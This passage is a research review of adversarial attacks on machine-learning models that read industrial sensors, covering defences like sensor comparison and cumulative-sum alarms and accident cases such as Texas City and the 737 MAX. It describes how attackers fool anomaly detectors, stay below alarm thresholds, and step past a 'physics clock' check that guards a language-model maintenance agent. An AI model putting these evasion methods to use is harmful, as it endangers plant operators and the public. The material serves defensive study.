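The single-input results are weaker evidence of a flaw in the networks than they seem. The limit applies to the false value itself, not to its distance from the true one, so an attacker can report an inlet speed of 4.77 metres per second when the true speed is 4.0. Because pressure loss in turbulent flow grows roughly with the square of the speed, even a perfect model given that speed would predict a loss about 42% too high. In three of the four networks, every successful single-input attack falsified either the inlet speed or the inlet temperature. Random attacks rarely did, because they pick one of these two out of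 102 inputs only 2% of the time.

The sequential network's weakness looks more genuine, because attacks on it concentrated on the last few heat values. The network processes these values last, but they should have no special influence on the flow.

### Transfer to 8-bit models

An attacker can also train a copy of the model and compute the perturbation on the copy. For a small device, the copy will often be a full-precision network, while the device uses 8-bit numbers. The size of the perturbation strongly affects whether it still works at the lower precision.

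Rounding makes direct attacks harder because the output of an 8-bit model changes in steps, so its gradient is zero between the steps and undefined at them. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, estimated gradients for an image classifier and found that 70% of the values were zero at full precision and 88% at 8 bits. Rounding can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. When one query-based attack targeted the 8-bit classifier directly, the classifier's accuracy was 82.3%. Its accuracy fell to 29.9% on images that the same attack had computed on the full-precision version.

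Very small perturbations transferred poorly from the full-precision model to the 8-bit model. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, reduced the full-precision model's accuracy to 6.6%, but the 8-bit model classified 78.4% of the same images correctly. The average change to a colour value was about a quarter of an 8-bit step, so rounding probably erased much of it.

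Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, allowed changes of up to eight steps per colour value. Their attacker cannot read the model but can feed images into the device in place of the camera's signal and observe the resulting label. They collected 50,000 labels, which would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on the boards they timed, and trained a copy on them. The copy agreed with the original on only about five images in six, yet perturbations computed on it transferred about equally well to both versions:

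| Task | Version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising ten kinds of object | 8-bit | 85.3% | 38.0% |
| Recognising ten kinds of object | full precision | 84.8% | 40.2% |
| Detecting a person | 8-bit | 86.1% | 75.7% |
| Detecting a person | full precision | 86.5% | 74.4% |

Huckelberry and colleagues report figures showing that their attack is about as strong against full-precision models as against quantized ones, while several competing attacks become much weaker against 8-bit models. These results support a more modest conclusion than the paper's description of the attack as specific to quantized hardware.

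Both studies used images, and no comparable experiment on vibration or temperature data seems to exist. If 256 values cover a range of eight standard deviations, eight steps equal 0.25 standard deviations. Rounding the input would not remove a perturbation of that size, but only a test on the manufacturer's model could show whether it changes the label.

### One perturbation for every engine

Computing a new perturbation for each window takes time and requires the current readings. A universal perturbation avoids both problems because the attacker computes one fixed set of changes in advance and adds it to every window. Basak and colleagues introduced this attack for remaining-life prediction in 2021, using NASA's simulated turbofan data, and showed that it transferred between models.

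In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) repeated the attack with a cap on the change in each reading. Their model uses an engine's last 30 operating cycles to predict how many it has left, up to 125. They tested it on 10,196 windows from 100 engines. The perturbation shifted the prediction by 65.3 cycles on average, and 70.2% of the windows from healthy engines led to a false order for immediate maintenance. On a second dataset with six operating conditions and two types of fault, the proportion was 4.9%.

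The 70.2% also depends on the rule that turns a prediction into a decision. The model has a margin of error of 27.9 cycles in each direction. Under the printed rule, the system orders immediate maintenance only if the prediction plus this margin is below 25 cycles, which would require a prediction below −2.9. The paper's calculations better fit a rule that subtracts the margin instead, so that a prediction below about 53 is enough. Under the printed rule, the same attack would cause far fewer false alarms.

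Making a failing engine look healthy was much harder than the reverse. Even with a separate perturbation for each window, the attack could lower a typical prediction by 67 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. This is fortunate for the operator, because an unnecessary inspection costs less than an engine failure. However, the result is specific to this model, and another might be easier to push upwards.

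### Keeping an anomaly detector quiet

Attackers may also falsify readings to hide a real event in the plant. A common type of detector learns to compress normal readings and reconstruct them. Readings that do not fit the learned relations produce a large reconstruction error, which triggers an alarm.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) found in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that replaying old, normal readings hides an attack poorly unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. If the attacker controls fewer, replaying increases the number of alarms. For example, if a pump has stopped and the attacker replays yesterday's flow of 50 litres a minute while the motor current still reads zero, the two values contradict each other.

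Erba and colleagues therefore adjusted the readings the attacker controlled to match the rest. Their attacks worked against three types of neural network without access to the detector's internals, and they also demonstrated them in real time on an industrial testbed. A detector that compares many sensors makes simple replay harder, but an attacker who has learned the relations between the sensors can choose false readings that fit them.

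### From numbers to physical signals

In most of these experiments, the attacker writes false numbers directly into the data. This is realistic if the attacker has broken into the plant network, as Roy and colleagues assume, or has access to the circuit board, as Huckelberry and colleagues assume.

An attacker who uses sound or radio waves cannot set each reading separately, which can remove most of the attack's effect. For example, if half of the weights in the linear model with 100 inputs are +0.2 and half are −0.2, adding the same offset to every input leaves the score unchanged.

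Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, included physical limits of this kind in the calculation. The target was an armband that measures muscle signals with eight electrodes, and a neural network that recognises seven hand gestures from them. Xie had full access to the network and computed the perturbation digitally. The method averages the gradient over time at each frequency, so that the attack does not need exact timing, and over the electrodes, because the radio signal affects them all similarly. A transmitter then sent the perturbation to the armband in a laboratory.

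At one metre, the computed signal cut accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3%, about 17 percentage points lower than the 75.2% measured under random noise at the same transmitter power. At three metres, accuracy under the computed signal was 86.4%. Xie cites purely digital attacks on similar classifiers that cut accuracy from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that attacks are much less effective when carried out physically.

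This is weak evidence for the exact size of the effect. The transmission was physical, but the paper describes a person making gestures near the transmitter and also refers to a published dataset, without making clear which accuracy results came from live signals. It does not give the number of participants. It also reports the same accuracy of 58.3% for two different transmitter powers, and in one passage it gives 39.5% for a condition that has 58.3% elsewhere.

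### Repairing the input

A model can be defended by correcting suspicious readings before they reach it. *LOGIC-DIFF* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) does this with rules that engineers write about normal behaviour. A rule might require a reading to stay between two values, or limit how fast its average can rise. The method first changes the readings just enough to satisfy the rules. A diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise, then uses the adjusted readings as a guide to estimate the original ones. The forecasting model receives a mixture of the adjusted readings and the estimate, and the method corrects the resulting forecast in the same way.

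The main test used hourly traffic and air-quality data from Los Angeles. It covered seven quantities and used 24 hours of history to forecast the next six hours. The computed attacks had a combined length of at most 1.0. The table shows the mean squared error of the forecast.

| Readings | No defence | Adversarial training | LogiC-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.154 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| Bias of up to 1 standard deviation | 0.197 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
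| Sensor outage | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.246 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.207 |
| Gradient attack | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.197 |
| Gradient attack adapted to the defence | 0.355 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Attack with queries only | 0.261 | 0.210 | 0.183 |

A change of length 1.0, spread evenly over 168 readings, alters each by 0.077. If the units are standardised, the gradient attack did more harm with tiny changes than a bias of up to one standard deviation did.

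Adversarial training helped against the computed attacks but not against a sensor outage. LogiC-Diff had the lowest error under every attack. When the attacker took the defence into account, LogiC-Diff's error was still 53% higher than on unaltered readings, compared with 131% higher for the undefended model.

It is unclear how much the rules contribute on their own, because the paper's text and table disagree. For versions that only force readings or forecasts to satisfy the rules, the text reports errors of about 0.32 under a gradient attack, hardly better than no defence, while the table reports 0.22 to 0.28. In the same table, a version that repairs the input and then simply forces the forecast to obey the rules has an error of 0.173, which is better than the full method. The first correction step does not change false readings that satisfy all the rules.

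### Defences that the attacker knows about

A defence can also reject suspicious cases and refer them to a person. Arunkumar and colleagues used the turbofan data to compare three such checks with adversarial training. One rejects a window if its readings are too far from normal ones, measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. Another rejects a window if several models disagree too much about it.

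Their own check, which they call a physics clock, relies on the fact that an engine does not repair itself, so its remaining life cannot rise and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle it runs. The check compares each prediction with the last 30 it accepted and allows a difference of about 20 cycles. If those predictions imply that an engine now has 75 cycles left, the check accepts a prediction of 60 but rejects one of 10.

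The table shows how often healthy windows led to a false order for immediate maintenance. The last column gives the results when the attacker recomputed the perturbation to get past each defence.

| Defence | Unaltered windows referred to a person | False orders, fixed perturbation | False orders, attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
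| Disagreement between models | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Statistical distance | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Physics clock | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The statistical check stopped the fixed perturbation completely. To get around it, the attacker only has to calculate the largest shift in the prediction that keeps the distance below the threshold. This was possible for every window the team tried, and the typical undetected shift was 54 cycles. The check would have ranked first in a test that used only the fixed perturbation.

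The 4.6% for the physics clock applies to an attacker who has a single attempt. An attacker who falsifies successive windows can lower the prediction by about 20 cycles each time, because each accepted prediction becomes part of the history for the next check, much as with the cumulative-sum alarm. Four windows can be enough to get from 125 cycles to below 53. In a test with an idealised attacker of this kind, 63.8% of healthy windows led to a false order. That is worse than the results for adversarial training and the statistical check, although the tests used different windows. Those two defences evaluate each window separately, so an attacker gains no such advantage from repeated attempts.

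Updating the history only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced the figure to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the figure was 65.5% because the old reference no longer matched the engine's condition.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested how the false readings affected maintenance orders. In their system, a language model receives the predicted life and chooses immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. With the decision rule in its instructions but no other defence, it issued a harmful order in 54% of the attacked cases in which one was possible. Adding a program that rejects any decision that does not follow from the predicted life raised the share to 88%. On 102 of 300 attacked queries, the language model had chosen a harmless inspection, but the program rejected it because the false prediction called for immediate maintenance. With the physics clock in front of it, the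 combined system issued harmful orders in 12% of cases, compared with 8% for the clock alone.

An attacker may aim only to set off the alarm. A perturbation designed to do this made the physics clock refer 96.1% of queries to a person. The system then did hardly any work, though it also issued few wrong orders. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting how often each machine can refer queries to a person and treating a sudden rise in referrals across the whole fleet as a sign of attack, but they did not test either measure.

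## Experiments with defences on devices and in running processes

A defence inside the model has to work with whatever readings the signal chain delivers. Manufacturers can also act earlier, by keeping false signals out of the sensor, or later, by comparing its readings with the rest of the process. There is little evidence that the earlier measures work. Jiang and colleagues counted more than 70 papers on electromagnetic attacks since 2013 and found that most of the defences proposed against them lack experimental validation, partly because testing them requires new hardware. Many attack papers end with a short list of untested remedies, which makes the problem look easier than it is.

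### Shields, filters and wiring

A metal shield reflects or absorbs radio waves before they reach the wiring. A 40-decibel shield lets through one ten-thousandth of the power, so an attacker can cancel its effect by transmitting 10,000 times as much power. Jiang and colleagues therefore rate the robustness of shielding as low. But shielding still greatly reduces the number of people who could carry out an attack. Someone with a 5-watt transmitter would need 50 kilowatts instead, or would have to move from three metres away to about three centimetres if the power falls with the square of the distance.

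A radio shield does little to block sound. Damping material around the pump monitor's accelerometer would absorb some airborne sound, but the sensor must stay firmly attached to the housing it measures. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) also note in *Un-Rocking Drones* that damping and circuit changes require modifying the hardware, so these defences don't directly help sensors already in service.

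A low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range that the device needs. In the pump monitor, a one-stage filter that starts to act at 1,000 Hz would weaken a 9,900 Hz tone about tenfold, but it would also weaken a real bearing vibration at 2,000 Hz by more than half. A steeper filter avoids this loss but needs more parts. A filter placed after the amplifier cannot remove a constant offset that the amplifier has already created. Jiang and colleagues add that even an expensive filter can fail if a short piece of wire after it picks up the interference.

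Differential wiring sends the signal over two wires and measures the difference between them. Suppose the accelerometer's 12.5 millivolts travel as +6.25 on one wire and −6.25 on the other. Interference that adds 50 millivolts to both gives 56.25 and 43.75, which still differ by 12.5. If the second wire picks up only 49 millivolts, the difference becomes 13.5, an error of 0.1 g. The healthy pump's signal is only about 3 millivolts, and Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ghost Talk* that sensor signals of a few millivolts are especially sensitive to interference. Some attackers have deliberately made the two wires pick up different voltages.

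Optical fibre carries light instead of voltage, so radio waves cannot disturb the signal in the fibre. The converter then has to sit at the sensor end, the circuits in front of it remain exposed to radio waves, and sound can still shake the accelerometer's mass.

The table lists Jiang and colleagues' ratings of several defences. "Low" means that a stronger transmitter is enough to defeat the defence, "moderate" means that the attacker needs more knowledge and finer control, and "high" means that the defence removes the weakness.

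| Defence | Cost | Suits existing devices | Robustness | Studies of the defence itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | medium | yes | low | 1 |
| Low-pass filter | medium | no | low | none |
| Differential wiring | high | no | moderate | 1 |
| Optical fibre | high | no | high | 1 |
| Varied sampling times | medium | no | moderate | none |
| Anomaly detection, including sensor fusion | medium | yes | high | 5 |

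The rows for shielding, differential wiring and fibre all list the same single study. The "high" rating for anomaly detection looks generous, because attackers have stayed below the alarm thresholds in trials on plant equipment.

A designer can also run an unused wire next to the sensor wire and treat any voltage on the unused wire as interference. This costs little, but a nearby motor drive can produce such a voltage without any attack. Jiang and colleagues found no method that reliably distinguishes an attack from this kind of ordinary interference.

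### Sampling at unpredictable times

A 9,900 Hz tone looks like a 100 Hz vibration only because the pump monitor takes a sample exactly every 100 microseconds. Trippel and colleagues proposed sampling at random intervals instead. If the monitor delays each sample by a random time between zero and one full sampling interval T, the false 100 Hz vibration shrinks on average to

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)| = |sin(0.99π) / (0.99π)| ≈ 0.01

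of its original strength. The tone's energy remains in the data as noise, however, and raises the RMS as much as before. The attacker can no longer produce a chosen waveform but can still cause a false alarm. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, random sampling downgrades a controlling attack to a disrupting one.

The random delays also distort real vibration signals. If the software treats the samples as evenly spaced, a 1,000 Hz bearing vibration keeps about 98% of its strength but gains noise about 18% as strong as the vibration. The monitor could store the delays and correct for them, but this takes more computation than the usual frequency analysis. The delays must also be hard to predict. Jiang and colleagues cite recent work in which attackers synchronised their signal with a pseudo-random sequence.

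Trippel and colleagues also proposed averaging pairs of samples taken half a cycle apart at the sensor's resonant frequency. A tone at that frequency has opposite values in the two samples, so it cancels. If the tone's frequency is 5% off, about 8% of its amplitude remains. Real vibration at a tenth of the resonant frequency loses about 1% of its amplitude.

Neither method removes an offset caused by clipping in the amplifier. Trippel and colleagues describe both as software defences, but Jeong and colleagues list changes to sampling as hardware modifications. The difference probably depends on the sensor, because a microcontroller can change the timing of its own converter but often can't change the timing of one inside the sensor package.

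*ADC-Bank* describes a sensor with several circuits that process the same motion under different settings. One converter might sample at 10,000 Hz and another at 9,000 Hz. A real 100 Hz vibration appears at 100 Hz in both, but a 9,900 Hz tone appears at 100 Hz in the first and at 900 Hz in the second. In the experiments, comparing the circuits' outputs revealed sound injection on every motion-sensor model tested, from three vendors. The extra circuits cost less than a second sensor, but they share one moving mass. If sound produces a false signal within the normal frequency range, all the circuits deliver the same false reading.

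### Secret challenges

An active sensor, such as a radar or a light barrier, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. It can test for false echoes by switching off its transmitter at secret, random moments. Genuine echoes then stop, so any signal the receiver still picks up must come from somewhere else. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes this method, called PyCRA, which dates from 2015. In case studies, PyCRA detected false signals aimed at a magnetic encoder, which measures rotation, and helped the system keep working during some attacks. It also detected eavesdropping on radio tags.

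PyCRA depends on the attacker reacting too slowly to each silence, because the timing is secret only until the silence begins. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, showed in theory and on a medical drop counter that an attacker can bypass PyCRA completely. The sensor also measures nothing during the silences, so a controller that needs a reading at every step must estimate the missing ones.

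A passive sensor cannot use this method directly because it transmits nothing. The pump monitor's accelerometer responds to the motor, which the monitor cannot stop for a few milliseconds to check whether the vibration stops too. Some accelerometers have a self-test that moves the mass electrically. This can reveal a stuck sensor but may miss an injected signal, because the signal adds to the test movement and the expected response may still appear.

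Zhang and Rasmussen (2020), in *Detection of Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Sensor Systems*, adapted the idea by switching off the sensor itself. The microcontroller should then read a known voltage, such as zero, and anything else on the wire is interference. If the sensor is randomly on or off in each of 20 time slots, an attacker has about a one in a million chance of guessing the pattern. In the pump monitor, 20 missing samples would be about 1% of a batch, if the sensor recovers quickly each time it comes back on.

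This test works for radio interference in the wire but not for sound that moves the accelerometer's mass, because turning the sensor off removes that false signal along with the real one.

### Simple checks and combined sensors

Plausibility checks need the least memory and computation of any defence on a small device. A range check compares each sample with two limits, a rate check compares it with the previous value, and a stuck-value check counts identical samples. Together they need a few bytes of memory and a handful of operations per sample. The checks and their limits have to suit the signal. Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large US water facility and found that 91.5% of the signals were constant. A stuck-value check suits an accelerometer but would be useless for those signals.

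The pump monitor's raw signal constantly swings up and down, so a rate limit on single samples would have to be very loose. A limit on changes in RMS works better because bearings usually wear over weeks. It will raise false alarms when the pump starts or its load changes, unless the monitor also accounts for the operating state.

At this speed, a check that wrongly rejects one healthy batch in 10,000 would reject about 42 a day. Urbina and colleagues measure the average time between false alarms, from which an operator can see directly how often somebody will have to respond.

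Comparing several sensors can catch false readings that look plausible on their own, but as the theory showed, a vote works only while false sensors are in the minority. Fang and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by checking each sensor against a prediction from earlier trusted readings. In numerical experiments where the attacker did not know about the check, the estimates were almost as good as if the false sensors had been known. To counter an informed attacker, they added further checks, which greatly reduced the worst-case error but made the estimates slightly worse when there was no attack. They calculated the worst attack instead of trying many, and other trials could do the same.

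Sensor fusion, which combines readings and gives more weight to the more accurate ones, usually rejects a reading that is too far from the prediction, but the permitted distance grows when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose a thermometer has a typical error of 0.1 degrees and the system rejects differences of more than three combined standard deviations:

| Typical error of the prediction | Largest difference accepted | Weight of the thermometer | Largest shift in the estimate |
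|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 0.42 °C | 50% | 0.21 °C |
| 1 °C | 3.0 °C | 99% | 3.0 °C |

When the prediction becomes less certain, an attacker who controls the thermometer can move the estimate about 14 times as far in one step. The system accepts larger errors from the thermometer when it relies on the thermometer most. False satellite signals took control of the position estimate in the same way in the self-driving systems that Xiao and colleagues describe. A designer can limit the effect by capping the weight of any one sensor and treating prolonged dependence on one as a fault. The cap makes the estimate somewhat less accurate in normal operation.

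### Alarms in a water-treatment plant

Urbina and colleagues tested residual alarms in a room-sized water-treatment plant with six stages and twelve controllers, six of them backups. They compared a stateless test, which checks each residual separately, with a stateful test, the cumulative-sum alarm.

One stage doses acid to control the water's pH. The pump starts when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Below a pH of 5, the acid can damage membranes and pipes. The team altered the readings on the plant network so that the pH seemed too high and the pump kept running. Both tests detected this, with thresholds that gave a false-alarm probability of 1%. In another attack, the pump kept running after the command to stop, but its status signal showed that it had stopped. Only the stateful test detected this attack. The stateful test also caught several random attacks easily.

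This perfect record is weak evidence of how the alarm would perform against an attacker who knows about it. The team next assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model and the threshold, and calculated the most harmful readings that would stay below the threshold. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 unnoticed with the best of three process models, and less than three minutes with a simpler linear model. No model could prevent the damage indefinitely, and these settings produced a false alarm every few minutes.

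The results were better for a water tank, whose behaviour is easier to predict:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To make it overflow, the attacker has to build up an error of 0.3 metres before the reported level reaches 0.8 metres. The stateless test prevented this only when its threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The stateful test prevented a spill while raising one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

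For a single tank, that is still eight or nine false alarms a day. The estimate is also based on only about three alarms in eight hours of normal operation, so a longer run might give a quite different figure.

The stateful alarm would fit on almost any device, since it stores one running total. The process model takes most of the resources. The tank needs a single equation, but the best pH model was a much larger nonlinear one that the team had to fit to plant data.

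On the recorded traffic from the water facility, the stateful test again limited undetected attacks better. Predicting a signal from both its own past and a closely related signal helped further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. These attacks were calculated on recorded data, so the plant could not react to them.

A testbed adds that reaction, because a false reading changes what the controller does next. In the pH stage, the water responds to the acid pump only after a delay, so the pH swings widely even without an attack. The sensors also produce real noise. But the testbed was much smaller than the water facility, which had more than 100 controllers, and safety limited the experiments. Urbina and colleagues could not test hidden attacks that switch the pumps on and off rapidly, because this would have damaged the pumps, so they simulated such attacks on an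 electricity grid instead. They judge that recorded plant data gives the best estimate of false alarms, that simulation is best for studying the harm from attacks, and that a testbed is partly suitable for both.

An alarm also needs a safe response. A controller could ignore the suspicious sensor and use predicted values instead, but Urbina and colleagues warn that a false alarm must never lead the controller into an unsafe state. Stopping the machine at every alarm would hardly be acceptable for a component that triggers eight a day.

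### A camera that checks a robot

If an attacker replaces a robot's position readings with a recording of normal movement, a check that uses only those readings may not detect the attack. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared readings from a robot's joint encoders with those from an overhead camera that the robot's controller could not influence.

For each video frame, software marks which pixels show the robot. A small model calculates the six joint angles from this outline, and the residual r is the difference between the encoder angles and the camera's estimate. The system then computes

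g = (r − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − m) / Ω

where m is the residual it expects at that point in the work cycle, Σ describes how errors in the six joints vary together, and Ω how uncertain the prediction is at that moment. It raises an alarm when g exceeds about 18.5, which should happen in 0.5% of normal frames.

The team trained the system on ten normal cycles of one assembly robot. They then replayed normal encoder readings while the robot moved its gripper 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres too low, with three trials for each distance. At every distance, the system raised more alarms than three simpler versions of itself, and raised them sooner. Its advantage was largest at the smallest distances.

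The camera's typical error was 2.8 degrees per joint. Half a metre from the joint, that is an error of about 2.4 centimetres, twelve times the smallest deviation. The method can still work because much of the error repeats in every cycle and m removes it. None of the four scenarios replayed old readings while the movement was unaltered. Such a trial would show how much of the alarm came from the lowered gripper and how much from small timing differences between cycles.

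A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per frame would produce about three false alarms in a normal cycle, which has about 634 frames and lasts 21 seconds. An operator would need a further rule, such as requiring several alarms in a row. Aftabi and colleagues did not use a cumulative test, but they suggest that one could shorten the delay before detection.

The method needs a fixed camera with a clear view, and the team tested it on only one robot and one task. They did not test an attacker who also manipulated the camera or planned the movement to stay within the expected residuals. The method needs too much memory for a device like the pump monitor. Even at one bit per pixel, an outline of 640 by 480 pixels needs 37.5 KiB, more than four times the working memory of the in-sensor bearing classifier of Garavagno and colleagues. The principle would also apply to a simpler second sensor.

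### Which checks would help the pump monitor

Suppose the pump monitor uses the following checks, with limits chosen for illustration:

- Range: no sample may exceed 10 g.
- Average: the average of a batch must be within 0.1 g of zero.
- Stuck value: no more than 300 samples in a row may be identical.
- Jump: the RMS may not change by more than 0.1 g in a day.
- Two rates: converters at 10,000 and 9,000 Hz must show the same frequencies.
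- Switch-off: the wire must carry no signal while the sensor is off.
- Second sensor: a vibration sensor of another type, with its own cable, must show the same RMS to within 0.1 g.

The true vibration is 0.3 g in the first six rows of the table and 0.5 g, from a worn bearing, in the last two.

| False reading | Checks that catch it |
|---|---|
| A single spike of 11 g | range |
| A constant offset of 0.4 g | average, jump, second sensor |
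| A value stuck at zero | stuck value, jump, second sensor |
| Sudden random noise of 0.4 g | jump, second sensor |
| A 9,900 Hz sound that appears as a 100 Hz vibration and grows to 0.4 g over a week | two rates, second sensor |
| Radio interference that the amplifier turns into a 100 Hz signal, growing to 0.4 g over a week | switch-off, second sensor |
| A slow loss of sensitivity that keeps the reading at 0.3 g while the bearing wears | second sensor |
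| The same loss in both sensors, because their shared bracket is coming loose | none |

The first four checks run on the existing hardware and catch the cruder errors. They miss changes that build up slowly, and tightening the jump limit would only produce more false alarms when the load changes. The second sensor catches everything except the spike and the loose bracket, but it may cost more than the rest of the monitor's electronics.

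With the loose bracket, both sensors measure the bracket's motion correctly, but that motion no longer represents the bearing housing's. An attacker who could reduce both signals by the same amount would produce the same readings. Mounting the second sensor separately would expose the loose bracket and force the attacker to reach two places at once.

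## Accidents, attacks and field records

In the pump monitor, comparing two sensors would catch most false readings. Official investigations describe accidents in plants and aircraft where such a comparison was missing or did not work. In 2005, a fuel depot in England and a refinery in Texas exploded after level measurements failed. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after sensors gave false readings to their flight software. None of these systems used a learned model, and the false readings did not come from attacks. The cases still matter for edge devices because a learned model would have received the same readings.

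### Level gauges at Buncefield and Texas City

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report on the causes, the level shown by the tank's gauge stopped rising at 3:05 the next morning although the tank was still filling. The tank's three high-level alarms all used this gauge, so they stayed silent. An independent switch that should have closed the pipeline's valves did not work because the installers had left out a padlock that held its test lever in position. They apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and the vapour exploded soon after six. More than 40 people were hurt.

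A constant level is normal in a tank that nobody is filling, so a stuck-value check would need data on whether fuel is arriving. Later versions of the gauging system could compare the level with filling data and raise an alarm if the two did not match. The pipeline carried 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when its flow rose to 900. Even at the lower rate, ten minutes of filling adds about 92,000 litres, or 1.5% of the tank's capacity, if no fuel leaves. The supervisors could not make this comparison themselves because their control room did not show the pipeline's flow rate.

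An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how a 52-metre tower filled almost to the top while its level transmitter, which covered only a short span near the bottom, showed a falling level.

| Time | Displayed level (share of the transmitter's span) | True height of the liquid |
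|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 99% | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 30 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 48 m |

The transmitter measured how strongly the liquid lifted a solid body hanging in it. Once the liquid covered the body, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, so it fell as the liquid got hotter and less dense. From tests, the CSB calculated that the submerged transmitter would show 100% at a density of 0.705 times that of water. The hot liquid was about 0.55 times as dense as water, and 0.55/0.705 is 78%, the value on the display. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid.

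This reading would have passed a range check, a rate check and a stuck-value check. A model trained on earlier startups would also have classed it as normal, because operators typically kept the level well above the prescribed 50%. Comparing it with the flows into and out of the tower would have shown that it was wrong. At 10:10 a.m., pumps were adding 20,000 barrels a day, and a flow meter wrongly showed 4,100 leaving through a closed valve. Even by these figures, the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day, so its level should not have been falling. The operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit but not the flow into it.

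The other safeguards had also failed. A separate high-level alarm had worn and misaligned parts, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. Another alarm, on the drum that received liquid from the tower's relief valves, had a hole in its float. Technicians tested that alarm every six months, but usually by pushing the float up with a rod, which checked the switch but not whether the float could still float.

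### One angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, software acted directly on a false sensor reading, whereas a person at the two plants could still have questioned the display. The reading came from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft can stall if this angle becomes too large. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the sensor's reading was too high. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), which lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

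The Lion Air crash killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) states that the aircraft had received a replacement sensor the day before. Bellamy (2019) traces the replacement to a repair company and gives the sensor's error as 21 degrees, which the airline did not detect. The repair therefore introduced a worse sensor problem than the one it was meant to fix.

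The same error had caused the same sequence of events on the previous day's flight, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). The pilots received false speed and altitude warnings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. That crew survived, apparently with the help of a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit.

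An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The US accident investigator NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had hit an angle-of-attack sensor and broken off its vane. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reports that this contradicts the Ethiopian investigators' finding that the sensor was defective. The two agencies also disagree about whether the crew could have recovered the aircraft, but they agree that the flight-control software MCAS contributed to the accident.

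A constant offset and a broken vane are different faults, but MCAS responded to both in the same way. The aircraft had a second angle-of-attack sensor on the other side of the nose, and a disagreement between the two would have been reason enough for MCAS to stop intervening and leave control to the pilots. Replacing MCAS's fixed rule with a neural network would not have helped if the network had used the same single sensor.

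### Replayed readings in Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) describe how Stuxnet used previously unknown software flaws to manipulate the controllers. The malware recorded normal readings and replayed them while disturbing the process, so the monitoring systems kept showing normal operation.

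The attackers replaced the readings inside controllers they had already compromised and did not physically interfere with the sensors, so shielding, filters or random sampling times would not have stopped them. A separate sensor with its own connection to the operators might have revealed the disturbance. Erba and colleagues found that replay works poorly when an attacker controls only some of the readings, but a compromised controller can falsify every reading that passes through it.

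Stuxnet is strong evidence that false readings can be useful to an attacker. The attackers falsified the readings with malware on the industrial controllers, so the case is only weak evidence about signal injection.

### Camera-based driving in poor visibility

A learned system can also fail in use because its sensors no longer give it enough information. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, uses neural networks to interpret camera images. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating FSD crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

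In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

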